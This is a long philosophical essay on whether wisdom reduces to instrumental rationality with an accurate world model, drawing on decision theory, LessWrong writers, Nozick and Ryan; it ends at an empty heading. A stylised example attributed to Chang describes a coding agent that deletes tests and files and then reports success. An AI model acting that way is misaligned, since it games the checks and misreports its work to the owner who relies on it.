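# Is wisdom just instrumental rationality with an accurate world model?

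## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In ordinary speech, wisdom is sound judgement about how to act and how to live. Philosophers in many traditions rank it as the highest good a knowing mind can have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), but they disagree about whether a wise person must be morally good, live well, or know any science. Some decision theorists and rationalist writers (the latter mostly connected with LessWrong, an online forum about clear thinking) hold that wisdom consists only of believing what is true and choosing what works. Some of them add that any sufficiently capable mind will therefore be wise.

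An example from Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* shows what is in dispute. A reader has an early appointment but is still deep in a book at 1:00 a.m. She reasons, correctly, that going to sleep at 1:15 instead of 1:00 will hardly affect how awake she is tomorrow, so she reads another chapter. At 1:15 she reasons the same way, and she keeps going until 6:40, when she has barely any time left to sleep. A week later she is up late before another early morning and makes the same calculation.

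She may not have known that when she allows herself one more chapter, she tends to read twenty. Or she may have known this but lacked a plan, such as leaving the book downstairs. Ruthenis thinks she should have stopped trusting her estimate and looked at how such estimates had turned out before. All three explanations fit the lean account. But suppose she knew her habit, had an easy way to break it, and read on because she gave the appointment less weight than she should have. It is much less clear that she then lacked a fact or a plan, and most of the dispute is about cases like this.

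### Beliefs, means and ends

Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence, with confidence that matches how often one is right. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. In the LessWrong essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to drawing a map that matches the territory. A world model is the whole map, an agent's representation of how things are and what would follow from its actions. An accurate world model can include uncertainty, but it also has to include the agent. The reader may have been right about the clock, the book and the effects of losing fifteen minutes' sleep, and wrong only about herself.

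Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's ends, given one's beliefs. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, uses the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps to quit. A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. The smoker probably wants to quit for her health, and she may want health for the sake of other things. Wherever these reasons stop, she has a final end, and she may well have several.

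The words "given one's beliefs" mean that a person can be instrumentally rational while acting on a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and mixes one from a bottle that she thinks contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Her intention coheres with her desire and her beliefs, so in that sense she is instrumentally rational, even though she is about to drink petrol. The lean account also requires an accurate world model because choosing means well is not enough for wisdom if the beliefs behind the choice are inaccurate.

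The same entry describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. His beliefs are true and his means are effective. Philosophers who base reasons for action on the agent's desires must accept that he ought to press the button, while those who base them on what is valuable regardless of those desires can deny it. Anyone who holds the lean account of wisdom must either call this man wise or find something he has overlooked.

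The entry also describes a view it calls Humean, that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. Someone could accept this view and still reject the lean account by holding that wisdom is more than being rational.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists have a standard way of making "the means that best serve one's ends" precise. The expected utility of an action is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability and summed:

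EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) · U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* stands for each of its possible outcomes, P(o|a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is its utility, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The agent calculates the sum for every available action and takes the one with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the rivals to expected utility, calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It also lists infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as serious challenges to the theory.

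The reader at one in the morning can stop now or read one more chapter. For illustration, suppose stopping now has utility 0, reading one chapter and then stopping has utility 2, and reading until 6:40 has utility −50. If she thinks the chance of reading until 6:40 is 1 per cent, one more chapter has an expected utility of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−50) = 1.48, so she should read on. Now suppose the true chance, judging by her record, is 50 per cent. The expected utility is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24, so she should stop. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance is 1 in 26, a little under 4 per cent.

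| Chance of reading until 6:40 | Utility of reading until 6:40 | EU of one more chapter | EU of stopping now | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −50 | 1.48 | 0 | Read on |
| 50% | −50 | −24 | 0 | Stop |
| 50% | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | Read on |

In the last row her beliefs are accurate and only her preferences have changed. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, with a ruined night at the bottom, but she now minds it very little, so by the formula she should go on reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives a similar example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Taking the umbrella wins by 5 to 4 under one set of utilities, but leaving it at home wins by 4.4 to 4 under another set that ranks the outcomes identically. So the advice depends on how much the agent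 cares about each outcome as well as how she ranks them, and better information about the weather does not determine how much she should mind getting wet.

Philosophers disagree about what U measures, and the choice affects the whole question. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to be pleasure or happiness. The philosopher John Broome reads it as objective betterness, so a higher number means a better outcome, not just one the agent prefers. On Broome's reading, an agent that maximises expected utility is already aiming at the good, so the lean account of wisdom would include good ends through its definition of U. Most contemporary decision theorists take utility to measure the agent's own preferences, whatever they are (they need not be selfish). The dispute about wisdom is only interesting on that reading, so U has that meaning from here on.

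The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this form of decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. The lean account of wisdom requires an accurate world model, which restricts beliefs, but it adds no requirement on desires.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

The identity claim is that wisdom is nothing more than instrumental rationality with an accurate world model. Because the claim is about what wisdom is, facts about how clever people or machines behave cannot settle it without a prior view of what counts as wise.

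The automatic claim is that a sufficiently capable agent will be wise without anyone separately aiming at wisdom. This is a prediction about agents, and in principle one could check it.

Writers often assert both claims together. Ruthenis calls wisdom "an additional trick for making correct plans or inferences", which comes close to the identity claim. He also argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's) would strive to be wise because wisdom helps with long-term planning. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, a position paper on the design of AI systems, calls the combined view the "intelligence-completeness thesis" and rejects it. As he states it, the thesis is that wisdom is not a separate property, because a sufficiently intelligent system already considers the long run, the people affected and the losses it cannot undo,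 all of which bear on whether it reaches its goals. The claim that wisdom is not a separate property is an identity claim, and it needs different support from the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system already considers these things, which is the reason for expecting wisdom to arrive automatically.

The identity claim could be true even if the automatic claim is false. Every real agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited time, memory and computation. As Yudkowsky's essay concedes, nobody can carry out the full calculations of probability and decision theory on most real problems. Real agents therefore approximate, and they may do so well in one area and badly in another. An agent could become superb at engineering while its estimates of its own reliability stayed poor. Basin's *What is Wisdom?* suggests one way this might happen. Predicting how people will behave depends on long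 and varied experience, so an agent could gain reasoning power much faster than it gained the data it needed. If wisdom is just instrumental rationality with an accurate world model, such an agent would fall short of wisdom because it fell short of that rationality, and greater capability of the usual kind might never fix this. A commenter on Basin's essay replies that a superintelligent agent would notice that it lacked data and collect some. That is a reasonable expectation, but it is a further assumption about how the agent works and does not follow from the identity claim.

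The reverse combination is also possible. Suppose that wisdom requires good final ends, and that minds which reason well enough come to recognise what is good and to want it. Capable agents would then be wise, but their wisdom would still be more than the effective pursuit of whatever they happened to want, just as having a heart is different from having kidneys even if every animal with kidneys has a heart. This combination is hard to reconcile with the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final end. In a less ambitious version, agents would become wise through their training instead of by recognising what is good. Chang, who thinks that designers have to install wisdom deliberately, allows that a system trained on records of human deliberation may pick up patterns of reasoning that look wise, but he doubts that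 these would hold up in unfamiliar conditions or under adversarial pressure.

Foolish behavior by a capable agent is therefore evidence against the automatic claim, but it has little bearing on the identity claim. If a capable agent behaves wisely, that is also little evidence that its wisdom is nothing but rationality.

### Test intelligence, rationality and capability

People arguing about this subject often draw a conclusion about judgement from a fact about intelligence, but change what they mean by "intelligence" partway through.

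Intelligence, as tests measure it, is the ability to solve a well-formed problem that someone else has set. Basin, drawing on *What Intelligence Tests Miss* by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, points out that a person can do well on an IQ test or a college entrance exam and still behave foolishly when nobody has told them there is a problem to solve. The reader with her book would presumably have handled her situation easily if it had been an exam question. Basin's essay is a forum post that reports the book's ideas second-hand, so it is more useful for explaining the distinction than as evidence of how closely test scores and sensible behaviour are related.

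Instrumental rationality is how well an agent tends to use the abilities it has to get what it wants. Someone with a middling test score who reliably takes good steps towards her goals is more instrumentally rational than a brilliant person who does not. It is also judged by the agent's own goals, whereas a test is marked against a standard the examiner chooses.

For AI systems, "capability" usually means the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can perform. Chang observes that AGI is, on most working definitions, a claim about capability and implies nothing about which goals the system pursues. He illustrates the gap with a stylised example, not a real incident, in which a coding agent is told to clean up a repository, the store of a software project's files. The agent deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. It is clearly capable, but whether it was instrumentally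 rational depends on its goal. It did well if the goal was a tidy-looking repository and badly if the goal was software that its owner could rely on. An observer could not tell from a capability score alone which of these goals the agent had.

Definitions of capability can also decide the automatic claim in advance. Ruthenis defines AGI as a system that can discover new abstractions in any environment that has them, and use them fluently in pursuit of its goals. He acknowledges that this conflicts with the more usual definition, on which AGI can do most of the cognitive tasks a human can. A system that met his definition would already be good at a large part of what he means by wisdom. A system that met only the usual definition might or might not know when to distrust its own plans. The phrase "sufficiently capable" creates the same problem, because anyone can dismiss a counterexample by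 saying that the foolish agent was not capable enough. The claim has content only if one can judge capability without first judging wisdom.

### Where critics object

LessWrong's topic page *Wisdom* briefly describes wisdom as the ability to act well in the world at large. Acting "well" can mean acting successfully or acting as one should, and most philosophers who write about wisdom require both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wisdom quotes Robert Nozick's long list of what a wise person needs to understand, which begins with the most important goals and values of life before turning to the means of reaching them. The entry also reports three conditions from Stephen Grimm: the wise person knows what is good or important for well-being, knows where she stands in relation to it, and knows a strategy for getting it. Knowing a strategy is part of instrumental rationality,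 and knowing where one stands is part of an accurate world model, but knowing what is good or important does not fit as easily under either.

Critics raise three objections to the identity claim. The first is that a wise person chooses her final ends well and gives up bad ones, while instrumental reasoning can start only once some end is in place. The second is that a wise person knows what matters, and someone could know all the facts without knowing this. The third is that a wise person holds back when she may be wrong, while an agent maximising expected utility would act on its best estimate.

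## The case that wisdom is effective goal pursuit with accurate beliefs

Writers who hold the lean account of wisdom usually start from a theory of rationality so broad that wisdom seems to have little left to add. Yudkowsky set out one such theory in two LessWrong posts in 2009. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, published on 16 March, he sometimes calls instrumental rationality "winning", which need not come at anyone else's expense, because a person may well care about other people.

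### Rationality as whatever wins

In *Rationality is Systematized Winning*, posted on 3 April, Yudkowsky says he took the word "winning" from his work on Newcomb's problem. In this problem, an imaginary superbeing called Omega offers a player two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1 million if Omega has predicted that the player will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Omega has been right 99 times out of 100. Yudkowsky says that most philosophers and decision theorists would take both boxes, because the player's choice cannot change what Omega has already put in the opaque one.

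If Omega's record holds for every kind of player, people who take only the opaque box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Those who recommend taking both reply that Omega is rewarding a certain type of person, and that anyone who took only the opaque box would have been $1,000 richer taking both. Yudkowsky thinks it is futile to insist that a choice was reasonable when it predictably leaves people poorer. He says that if a supposedly irrational agent does better "on a systematic and predictable basis", we should reconsider what we mean by "rational".

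The same rule applies to wisdom. Suppose a wise farmer reliably gets more of what she wants than a neighbour who has the same wants and land and prides himself on being rational. Yudkowsky's rule implies that the neighbour was not fully rational, and that a correct description of rationality would include whatever the farmer does differently. Nobody could then be wiser than a rational agent in any way that reliably improved results.

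The word "systematized" is there to exclude luck. A commenter on the post imagines a bet on two dice that have already been rolled. The bettor wins $100 if they sum to less than 5 and loses $10 if they sum to more than 5. Of the 36 possible rolls, 6 win, 26 lose and 4 make exactly 5, so the bet is worth 100 × 6/36 − 10 × 26/36, or about $9.44. A bystander who has glimpsed a six on one die knows that the bet will lose. Given what the bettor knows, he should take the bet, and losing does not make him unwise. But he would gain nothing by refusing to look at the dice to keep his estimate at $9.44.

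Yudkowsky later regretted how people used the slogan. In a December 2023 remark that another commenter quotes, he says he meant a person's record of winning as a check on how rational she can claim to have been. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, a later LessWrong post, calls the slogan "a bit of a trap" but says it was useful against people who clung to rituals of logic that got in the way of their own goals. So people can use the slogan to test proposed rules of thinking, but it does not by itself supply those rules.

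LessWrong describes wisdom as the ability to act well in the world at large, which is very close to this idea of rationality if acting well means getting what one wants. Some members of the forum still feel a difference. In *What's the difference between Wisdom and Rationality?*, Yoav Ravid writes that he can say what he means by rationality but not what he means by wisdom, and that part of wisdom seems to fall outside rationality. Anyone who claims the two are the same has to explain this feeling, and Ruthenis makes the most detailed attempt.

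### Five kinds of wise behaviour

Ruthenis collects cases in which people would call one person wise and another merely smart, and sorts them into five kinds.

Some wise behaviour takes account of indirect effects. Ruthenis gives the example of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Someone who only counts lives might tell her to do it. For Ruthenis, the wise answer is no, because if doctors did this at scale, fear would stop people from seeking treatment, and more of them would suffer in the long run.

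Wise people also learn from their own past decisions. A reader who remembers staying up until 6:40 a.m. to finish last week's book goes to bed at once. A man takes an offensive remark as proof that the speaker hates him, then learns that she had no idea she had upset him. She apologises and never does it again. The next time someone offends him, he considers other explanations.

A third kind concerns the effect of being a person who makes a certain decision. Someone offers a pacifist $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1 per cent more willing to kill. He thinks he would still refuse to kill anyone after ten pills, and that $10 million would do a lot of good. But when he decides whether to take an eleventh, he is already 10 per cent more willing to kill, and he may find 20 per cent acceptable. At 20 per cent, he may find 40 acceptable. Ruthenis also puts blackmail in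 this category. A criminal chooses to blackmail Alice, who is careful and would pay $10,000 to make a threat go away, rather than Carol, who has a violent temper and might attack him. Carol's temper counts as wise only if she adopted it after reasoning that it would deter blackmailers.

People also show wisdom by deferring to common sense when they think they have found an opportunity that everyone else has missed. An investor who does this starts from a share's market price and adjusts it for anything special she knows, instead of working out the price from scratch. The last kind of wisdom is taking the outside view, or judging a case by how similar cases have turned out. A physicist who does this can be excited about her new theory and still allow a decent chance that it contains a mistake.

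In all of these cases, according to Ruthenis, the wise person reaches a conclusion that looks right and then predicts how well conclusions of that kind turn out. She may ask what would happen if everyone acted this way, what happened the last time she thought like this, or why nobody else has taken such an easy opportunity. The merely smart person stops once the conclusion looks right. This would explain why Ravid feels that wisdom is more than reasoning well about the problem at hand, since a person can do that without examining her own reasoning.

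The surgeon fits the pattern less well than the investor. Ruthenis's wise surgeon refuses to kill a patient because of what would follow if the practice spread, but that objection doesn't apply to a single killing that nobody would ever discover. Ruthenis could answer that she should defer to common sense even when she cannot see the reason for it. Many people would say that she refuses because she would be wronging the patient, and that view can explain why she is wise without any prediction about hospitals.

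### The formula and the late-night reader

Ruthenis writes the pattern as (Y → X) → Y, where Y is something in the world and X is whatever causes it. Y → X stands for reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. People do this when they plan, starting from a result they want and working back to an action that would produce it. The full formula takes this reasoning as its input and outputs a prediction about Y, that is, about what will actually happen to someone who reasons this way.

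For the late-night reader, let Y be how well her night turns out, counting both the pleasure of the book and the tiredness tomorrow, and let X be her choice to read on or stop. She uses the rule "read another chapter if it is worth more than the quarter-hour of sleep I would lose". Suppose each chapter takes fifteen minutes and adds 2 to Y, and losing n quarter-hours of sleep lowers Y by 0.5 × n². The first lost quarter-hour then lowers Y by 0.5, the second by 1.5 and the third by 2.5, because losing sleep gets worse the less of it remains.

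At 1:00 a.m. she compares 2 with 0.5 and correctly reads on. Her mistake is using 0.5 again at 1:15 and at every later check, so under her rule she should always keep reading. After twenty-three chapters it is 6:45, roughly when Ruthenis's reader gives up.

| What she does | Pleasure | Cost of lost sleep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 1:00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads two chapters and stops at 1:30 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
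| Follows her rule until 6:45 | 46 | 264.5 | −218.5 |

Each time she applied the rule, she expected to gain 1.5, but following it all night led to a loss of 218.5. Ruthenis's wise reader considers the effect on the whole night, so she distrusts the rule and goes to bed at 1:00.

The best option in the table, however, is to read two chapters and then stop. A reader who knew the true downside of every quarter-hour, and could act on it, would do that without needing to think about her own reasoning. The wise reader goes to bed at 1:00 and gives up a possible gain of 2 because she cannot rely on herself to stop after two chapters. Wisdom here is a correction that a bounded agent makes to estimates it has reason to distrust. Ruthenis accepts this, and says that someone with enough effort and computing power could derive wisdom from an accurate model of the subject alone, with no practical experience.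 This is good support for the identity claim, since the supposed extra ingredient is an easier substitute for a missing part of the world model.

The formula also applies to explanations. The man who took offence infers from a remark that the other person hates him, and the wise step is to predict whether she will go on behaving as though she did. Ruthenis is less sure of this half of the theory, which he says "seems off" to him.

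Checking one's reasoning is also reasoning, so it can go wrong too. Ruthenis points out that people overuse the outside view and that share prices are sometimes wrong. A wiser investor would notice such cases, which requires evaluating the check as well as the original reasoning. A bounded agent has to stop checking at some point, but Ruthenis gives no rule for when.

Ruthenis's essay won the second-largest prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, which had 90 entries. Two judges' comments appear in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The philosopher David Manley agrees that reasoning about one's own methods is an important part of wisdom, but he thinks Ruthenis described one characteristic thing that wise people do and not wisdom itself. Linh Chi Nguyen found that Ruthenis stated many of his claims without arguing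 for them. Manley's criticism seems right about the method, because five kinds of example that share a pattern show only that the pattern is common among wise people. Ruthenis also picked the examples himself, and none of them is a person who is wise because she stopped wanting something worthless.

### Why capable agents would want it

Ruthenis also argues that wisdom is "convergent", meaning that agents with very different goals would all have reason to acquire it. He describes the smart but unwise agent as one that does not question its ways of making decisions, mostly does not try to improve them, and considers only the immediate effects of its actions. Such an agent makes avoidable mistakes that hinder it whatever its goals are. An agent that can plan over long periods and in many areas would therefore try to be wise. Ruthenis adds that an AI system with superhuman general intelligence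 would work out wise rules of thumb faster than people do, with little or no prior experience of a subject.

This argument for the automatic claim is persuasive about why an agent would want wisdom, since almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that knows where its judgement tends to fail. It gives weaker support for the claim that capable agents become wise, which has to be settled by evidence. By Ruthenis's own account, wise reasoning is harder to compute than ordinary reasoning because it has to take in a whole class of past or possible decisions. A bounded agent therefore has to weigh the computation each check takes against the mistakes it would prevent. An agent that makes most of its decisions in a familiar setting, where its first answers are usually right, would have little reason to develop a habit of self-doubt. It might then lack the habit when it met an unfamiliar decision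 with much more at stake.

### Wisdom as stored experience

People associate wisdom with age, tradition and advice that the adviser cannot fully explain, which does not sound much like calculation. Rudolf Laine, who won the competition's top prize, has an explanation that fits the lean account. According to AI Impacts' summary of his essays, much of wisdom consists of mental qualities that come from amortised optimisation, which means solving a problem by applying the results of past data and computation. Direct optimisation means solving it by searching through the alternatives on the spot. A child who remembers 7 × 8 from a times table is using amortised optimisation, while a child who works it out by adding eights is using direct optimisation.

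Laine took the distinction from Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*. A later commentary on Beren's post recommends treating the two as ends of a spectrum, and most human decisions seem to mix them. For example, an experienced doctor recognises a common illness from memory, then works through the possibilities when something about the patient does not fit.

If Laine is right, a wise grandmother can give good advice without calculating because she and the people she learned from have already found the answers, often through trial and error. This would also explain why experience matters so much and why her reasons can be hard to recover, since a habit can outlast any memory of how it started. Laine expects stored answers to matter more when the world changes slowly, because past problems then resemble present ones. He thinks rapid change from AI will probably make them less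 important, although his model suggests they would not become irrelevant. He also argues that stored answers help people avoid large errors in strategy, where there are too many possible plans for anyone to search them all.

Manley objects that many inherited practices are not wise. One toolmaker may follow an old way of making arrows because she knows that generations of successful makers refined it and that she is unlikely to improve on it. Another may copy whatever his ancestors did out of superstition. Both are using amortised optimisation, and only the first is being wise. Some ideas have survived merely because they are good at spreading, and they do nothing for the people who hold them. Laine concedes that being a product of amortised optimisation is not enough to make something wise. What the first toolmaker has and the second lacks is a sound judgement about when the stored answer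 can be trusted, and that is the check Ruthenis describes. The two accounts therefore work better together. Laine explains where a wise person's first answers come from, and Ruthenis explains how she decides whether to rely on them. (Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues make this monitoring of one's own thinking, or metacognition, central to their account of wise machines.)

Oscar Delaney, a runner-up in the competition, also connects wisdom with intuition, but he does so to distinguish it from rationality. He thinks wisdom is best understood as more intuitive than carefully reasoned, and that wise intuitions are easy to pass on but hard to justify, so listeners have to take them on faith. He would therefore prefer early AGI systems to reason carefully and openly rather than dispense wisdom.

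The lean account does not limit rationality to explicit reasoning. If it did, Delaney's definition would make the identity claim false. Yudkowsky says that the same standards apply to hunches and wordless intuitions as to spoken arguments, so relying on an intuition with a good record is part of being rational. An intuition with a bad record is hardly wisdom on anyone's view. Delaney has noticed a real difference between two ways of thinking, but he has not found anything beyond good prediction that makes a person wise.

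### Graham's average and peaks

In *Is It Worth Being Wise?* (2007), the essayist and programmer Paul Graham reaches a related view by looking at how people use the words "wise" and "smart". He suggests that a wise person does well on average across all situations, while a smart person does spectacularly well in a few. Suppose one person scores 7 out of 10 in each of ten situations, and another scores 10 in two of them and 4 in the other eight. The first is wiser, with an average of 7, and the second is smarter, with an average of 5.2 but a higher peak. If people faced only one situation, the average and the peak would be the same. Graham thinks wisdom and intelligence have become more distinct as knowledge has become more specialised and people's abilities are tested in more kinds of situation.

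Graham's proposal resembles the lean account because it defines wisdom by results, but he denies that the results come from any single quality called wisdom. The word covers whatever helps a person choose well, including self-discipline, experience and empathy. A defender of the identity claim could say that these all aid accurate belief or effective action. The defender would still need a separate argument that they amount to one thing called rationality, because Graham would only have listed the causes of good choices.

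Graham also gives a reason to doubt the automatic claim. He thinks people become wise largely by curing childish qualities and intelligent largely by cultivating them, so beyond some point a person may have to choose between wisdom and intelligence. He cites brilliant people who are foolish outside their fields and his own observations about creative work. This evidence is suggestive but thin, and it concerns people, who have limited time to practice.

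An average also depends on how outcomes are scored. Someone who scores 8 in nine situations and 0 in the tenth averages 7.2, which is higher than someone who scores 7 in all ten. But if she scored the 0 for driving home drunk and killing somebody, few people would call her the wiser of the two. Graham could fix this by giving fatal mistakes a very low score, as a decision theorist would with a utility function, but he would then have to decide how bad each outcome is before he could say who was wise.

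### Nozick's list

A fair test of the lean account should use a description of wisdom written without that account in mind, such as Nozick's fifteen-item list from 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wisdom quotes him as saying that wisdom is what a person needs to understand to live well, cope with life's central problems and avoid the dangers that human beings face.

The table sorts them by whether better prediction and planning would give a person the understanding that Nozick describes, without changing what she wants or how strongly she wants each thing.

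| What the wise person understands | Do prediction and planning cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which means reach her goals without too great a cost | Yes | This is planning |
| What dangers threaten those goals | Yes | This is prediction |
| How to recognise and reduce those dangers | Yes | Prediction, then planning |
| What different types of people are like | Yes | Needed to predict behaviour |
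| What is not possible or feasible | Yes | Rules out plans that would fail |
| When a goal is sufficiently achieved | Yes | She compares what more of it would add with what her other goals would gain |
| When to take a long-term view | Yes | She compares later effects with present ones |
| How varied and stubborn facts, institutions and human nature are | Yes | Part of an accurate world model |
| What her real motives are | Yes | The world model includes her |
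| What is appropriate when | Partly | Covers what will work, but not what is decent or fitting |
| Which limits are unavoidable and how to accept them | Partly | Covers finding the limits, but acceptance is also an attitude |
| How to improve herself, her relationships and society | Partly | Covers the methods, but not what counts as an improvement |
| How to deal with tragedies, dilemmas and great good fortune | Partly | Covers practical steps, but not how much to grieve or which of two precious things to give up |
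| The most important goals and values of life | No | Planning starts from goals already in place |
| The true and unapparent value of things | No | Covers what things are useful for, but not what they are worth for their own sake |

The lean account covers nine of the fifteen items, a respectable result for a theory that mentions only beliefs and means. It even covers some that sound like matters of character. For example, knowing when one has enough money partly means seeing that another year's salary would satisfy one's desires less than another year with one's children.

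A defender can try to fit the bottom two items into this account as well. Perhaps knowing the most important goals of life means knowing what one most deeply wants, which is a fact about oneself and so belongs in the world model. And perhaps the "unapparent" value of a thing is a benefit people tend to overlook, such as how much a weekly chess game improves someone's mood. Wise people do know such things, but Nozick lists understanding one's real motives as a separate item, so he presumably meant something else by life's most important goals. He also writes of "true" value, which suggests that a person could know every effect a thing has and still misjudge its worth.

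The count of nine to two also makes the lean account look stronger than it is, because several of the items it includes depend on the ones it leaves out. When Nozick mentions means and dangers, he is talking about means to the most important goals of life and dangers to those goals. The madman at the nuclear button could understand the obstacles very well and still lack knowledge of means and dangers in Nozick's sense, because his goal is the wrong one.

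### Either it helps or it is not wisdom

Defenders of the lean account have a general reply to critics who say that wisdom requires some further quality, such as patience. If patient people reliably get better results than impatient ones, an agent that had accurate beliefs and chose its means well would be patient whenever patience helped, so the lean account already includes patience. If they do not, there is no reason to count patience as part of wisdom. The same reasoning applies to any other quality a critic might name.

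The argument extends Yudkowsky's point about rationality to wisdom. LessWrong's wiki page *Rationality is systematized winning* argues that success has real criteria, namely truer beliefs and more effective actions, so no ritual of thought is worth keeping for its own sake. This is effective against the trappings of wisdom. Someone with a slow voice and a fondness for proverbs may seem wise, but she isn't if her advice is no better than a stranger's. The argument also puts a fair burden on critics to explain what purpose any extra ingredient of wisdom serves.

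Some qualities might improve results by making beliefs less accurate. A commenter on *Rationality is Systematized Winning* mentions that people expect overconfidence from one another in social life. If a candidate's slightly inflated opinion of herself wins her jobs that an honest one would not, overconfidence helps her, but the lean account excludes it by requiring an accurate world model. The defender could reply that she only needs to act confident and could keep her private estimate accurate. That works for anyone who can act well enough. People who cannot must choose between accurate belief and effective action, and the lean account gives no basis for deciding which the wise person keeps. Another commenter imagines an Omega that fills the opaque box only for irrational players. If rational conduct is whatever wins, being irrational would be the rational way to win, and Omega's rule no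 longer makes sense. Such cases are rare, and they are more a problem for the definition than for anyone in practice.

The phrase "better results" raises a much larger difficulty. Suppose a man who has lived for status comes, in middle age, to care about friendship instead. His old way of life would bring him 9 units of status and 2 of friendship, and his new one brings 3 of status and 8 of friendship. The change took him from 9 to 3 by what he used to want, but from 2 to 8 by what he wants now. Many people would call the change wise, but whether it improved his results depends on which of the two scales is used.

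The defender may say that the man wanted friendship all along and only discovered it late. That is surely true of some people, and the lean account explains their change as an improvement in self-knowledge. But the argument was supposed to cover every case, including a man whose wants really changed. In his case, it gives a verdict only after someone decides which set of wants to judge him by.

Defenders of this view sometimes acknowledge that it does not settle which goals to pursue. A commenter who defends Yudkowsky's slogan writes that "for any fixed definition of 'good'" there will be better and worse methods of achieving it, and that winning means finding one of the better methods. This is true, but it does not tell us which definition to choose. Ruthenis draws the same limit in his discussion of AGI. He imagines an owner telling an AGI that follows the surface meaning of its instructions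 to earn as much money as possible by any means necessary. The system would work out very wisely what the command involves and how to carry it out, but he says it would not question whether the command was wise unless its designers had made it do so. He may mean only that the command would serve its owner's other values badly, in which case a better-informed owner would withdraw it, though an owner who wanted only money would have no reason to.

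## The view that wisdom is a wider kind of rationality

An owner who wants only money and pursues it with true beliefs and good plans meets the lean account's standard, but some philosophers and psychologists would deny that he is fully rational. They agree with Yudkowsky that wisdom is a form of rationality, but they think rationality also covers how a person treats others, what she feels, or what she wants. If they are right, the identity claim is half true, because wisdom is a wider kind of rationality than choosing means well.

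### Ryan's Deep Rationality Theory

The philosopher Sharon Ryan (2012), in *Wisdom, Knowledge and Rationality*, argues that a wise person is rational and deeply committed to becoming more so. She calls this the Deep Rationality Theory. Her older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides it into four conditions, all of which a wise person must meet:

1. She has justified beliefs about a wide variety of valuable academic subjects.
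2. She has a wide variety of justified beliefs about how to live rationally, in what she believes, in practical matters and in moral ones.
3. She is committed to living rationally.
4. She has very few unjustified beliefs and is sensitive to her limitations.

A practically rational person has a well-reasoned strategy for dealing with life and learns from her mistakes, though she need not always succeed. A morally rational person has good reasons for her beliefs about right and wrong, though she need not be a saint. Ryan also applies rationality to emotions. It is rational to feel deep sadness when a loved one dies, but not ordinarily when someone spills milk.

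Ryan wanted to keep the attractive parts of earlier theories, many of which hold that a wise person knows how to live well. Most defenders of these theories count moral virtue as part of living well. Ryan also ranks wisdom among the highest human virtues, and a deeply evil person could hardly have such a virtue.

Ryan argues that wisdom requires a commitment to living rationally, because someone could know all about how to live and still behave recklessly. The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb disagrees. He imagines a man who knows a great deal, including how to live well, but is so depressed that he wants only to stay in his room. Whitcomb would take this man's advice and call him wise. In her entry, Ryan replies that a wise person in this condition would still value living well and would try to get help. She adds that if the man really does not care, there is something irrational about knowing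 how to live well and refusing to try.

This irrationality cannot be instrumental, because the man wants to stay in his room and does so. Ryan must mean that a rational person who knew how to live well would want to live that way. That is a requirement on a person's ends, and the lean account has no such requirement.

### Justified belief and accurate belief

Ryan once held that wisdom requires knowledge. She gave this up because a person can know only what is true, and much of what people believed in the past has turned out to be false. Her earlier theory would therefore imply that Hypatia, Socrates, Confucius and Aristotle were not wise. She now requires justified beliefs instead of knowledge, because a belief can be justified without being true. Ryan also thinks that a woman with excellent reasons for her beliefs could be wise even if she did not realise that she was trapped in a simulated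 world, as in *The Matrix*.

Her theory therefore differs from the identity claim on beliefs as well as on ends. Taken literally, the identity claim implies that the woman in the simulation is not wise, because her world model is wrong about almost everything around her. The claim also has an odd implication for a man who forms his opinions by tossing a coin and is right every time by chance. He has an accurate world model while his luck lasts, but nobody who knew his method would call him wise.

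A defender could replace "accurate world model" with "epistemic rationality", so that wisdom requires beliefs that fit the evidence. This seems a clear improvement, because the woman who mistook petrol for gin would then be unlucky rather than foolish, provided she had good reason to believe the bottle held gin. But wisdom would be less closely tied to success, and that tie was much of the appeal of saying that rationality is whatever wins.

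The defender could instead require accuracy only about things that bear on how to live. Aristotle's mistakes about the planets would then not count against his wisdom. His view that some people are slaves by nature is harder to excuse, because it concerns how to treat other people. Even if he had what passed for good reasons in his time, many people would say this belief made him less wise.

### Fileva and Tresan's objections

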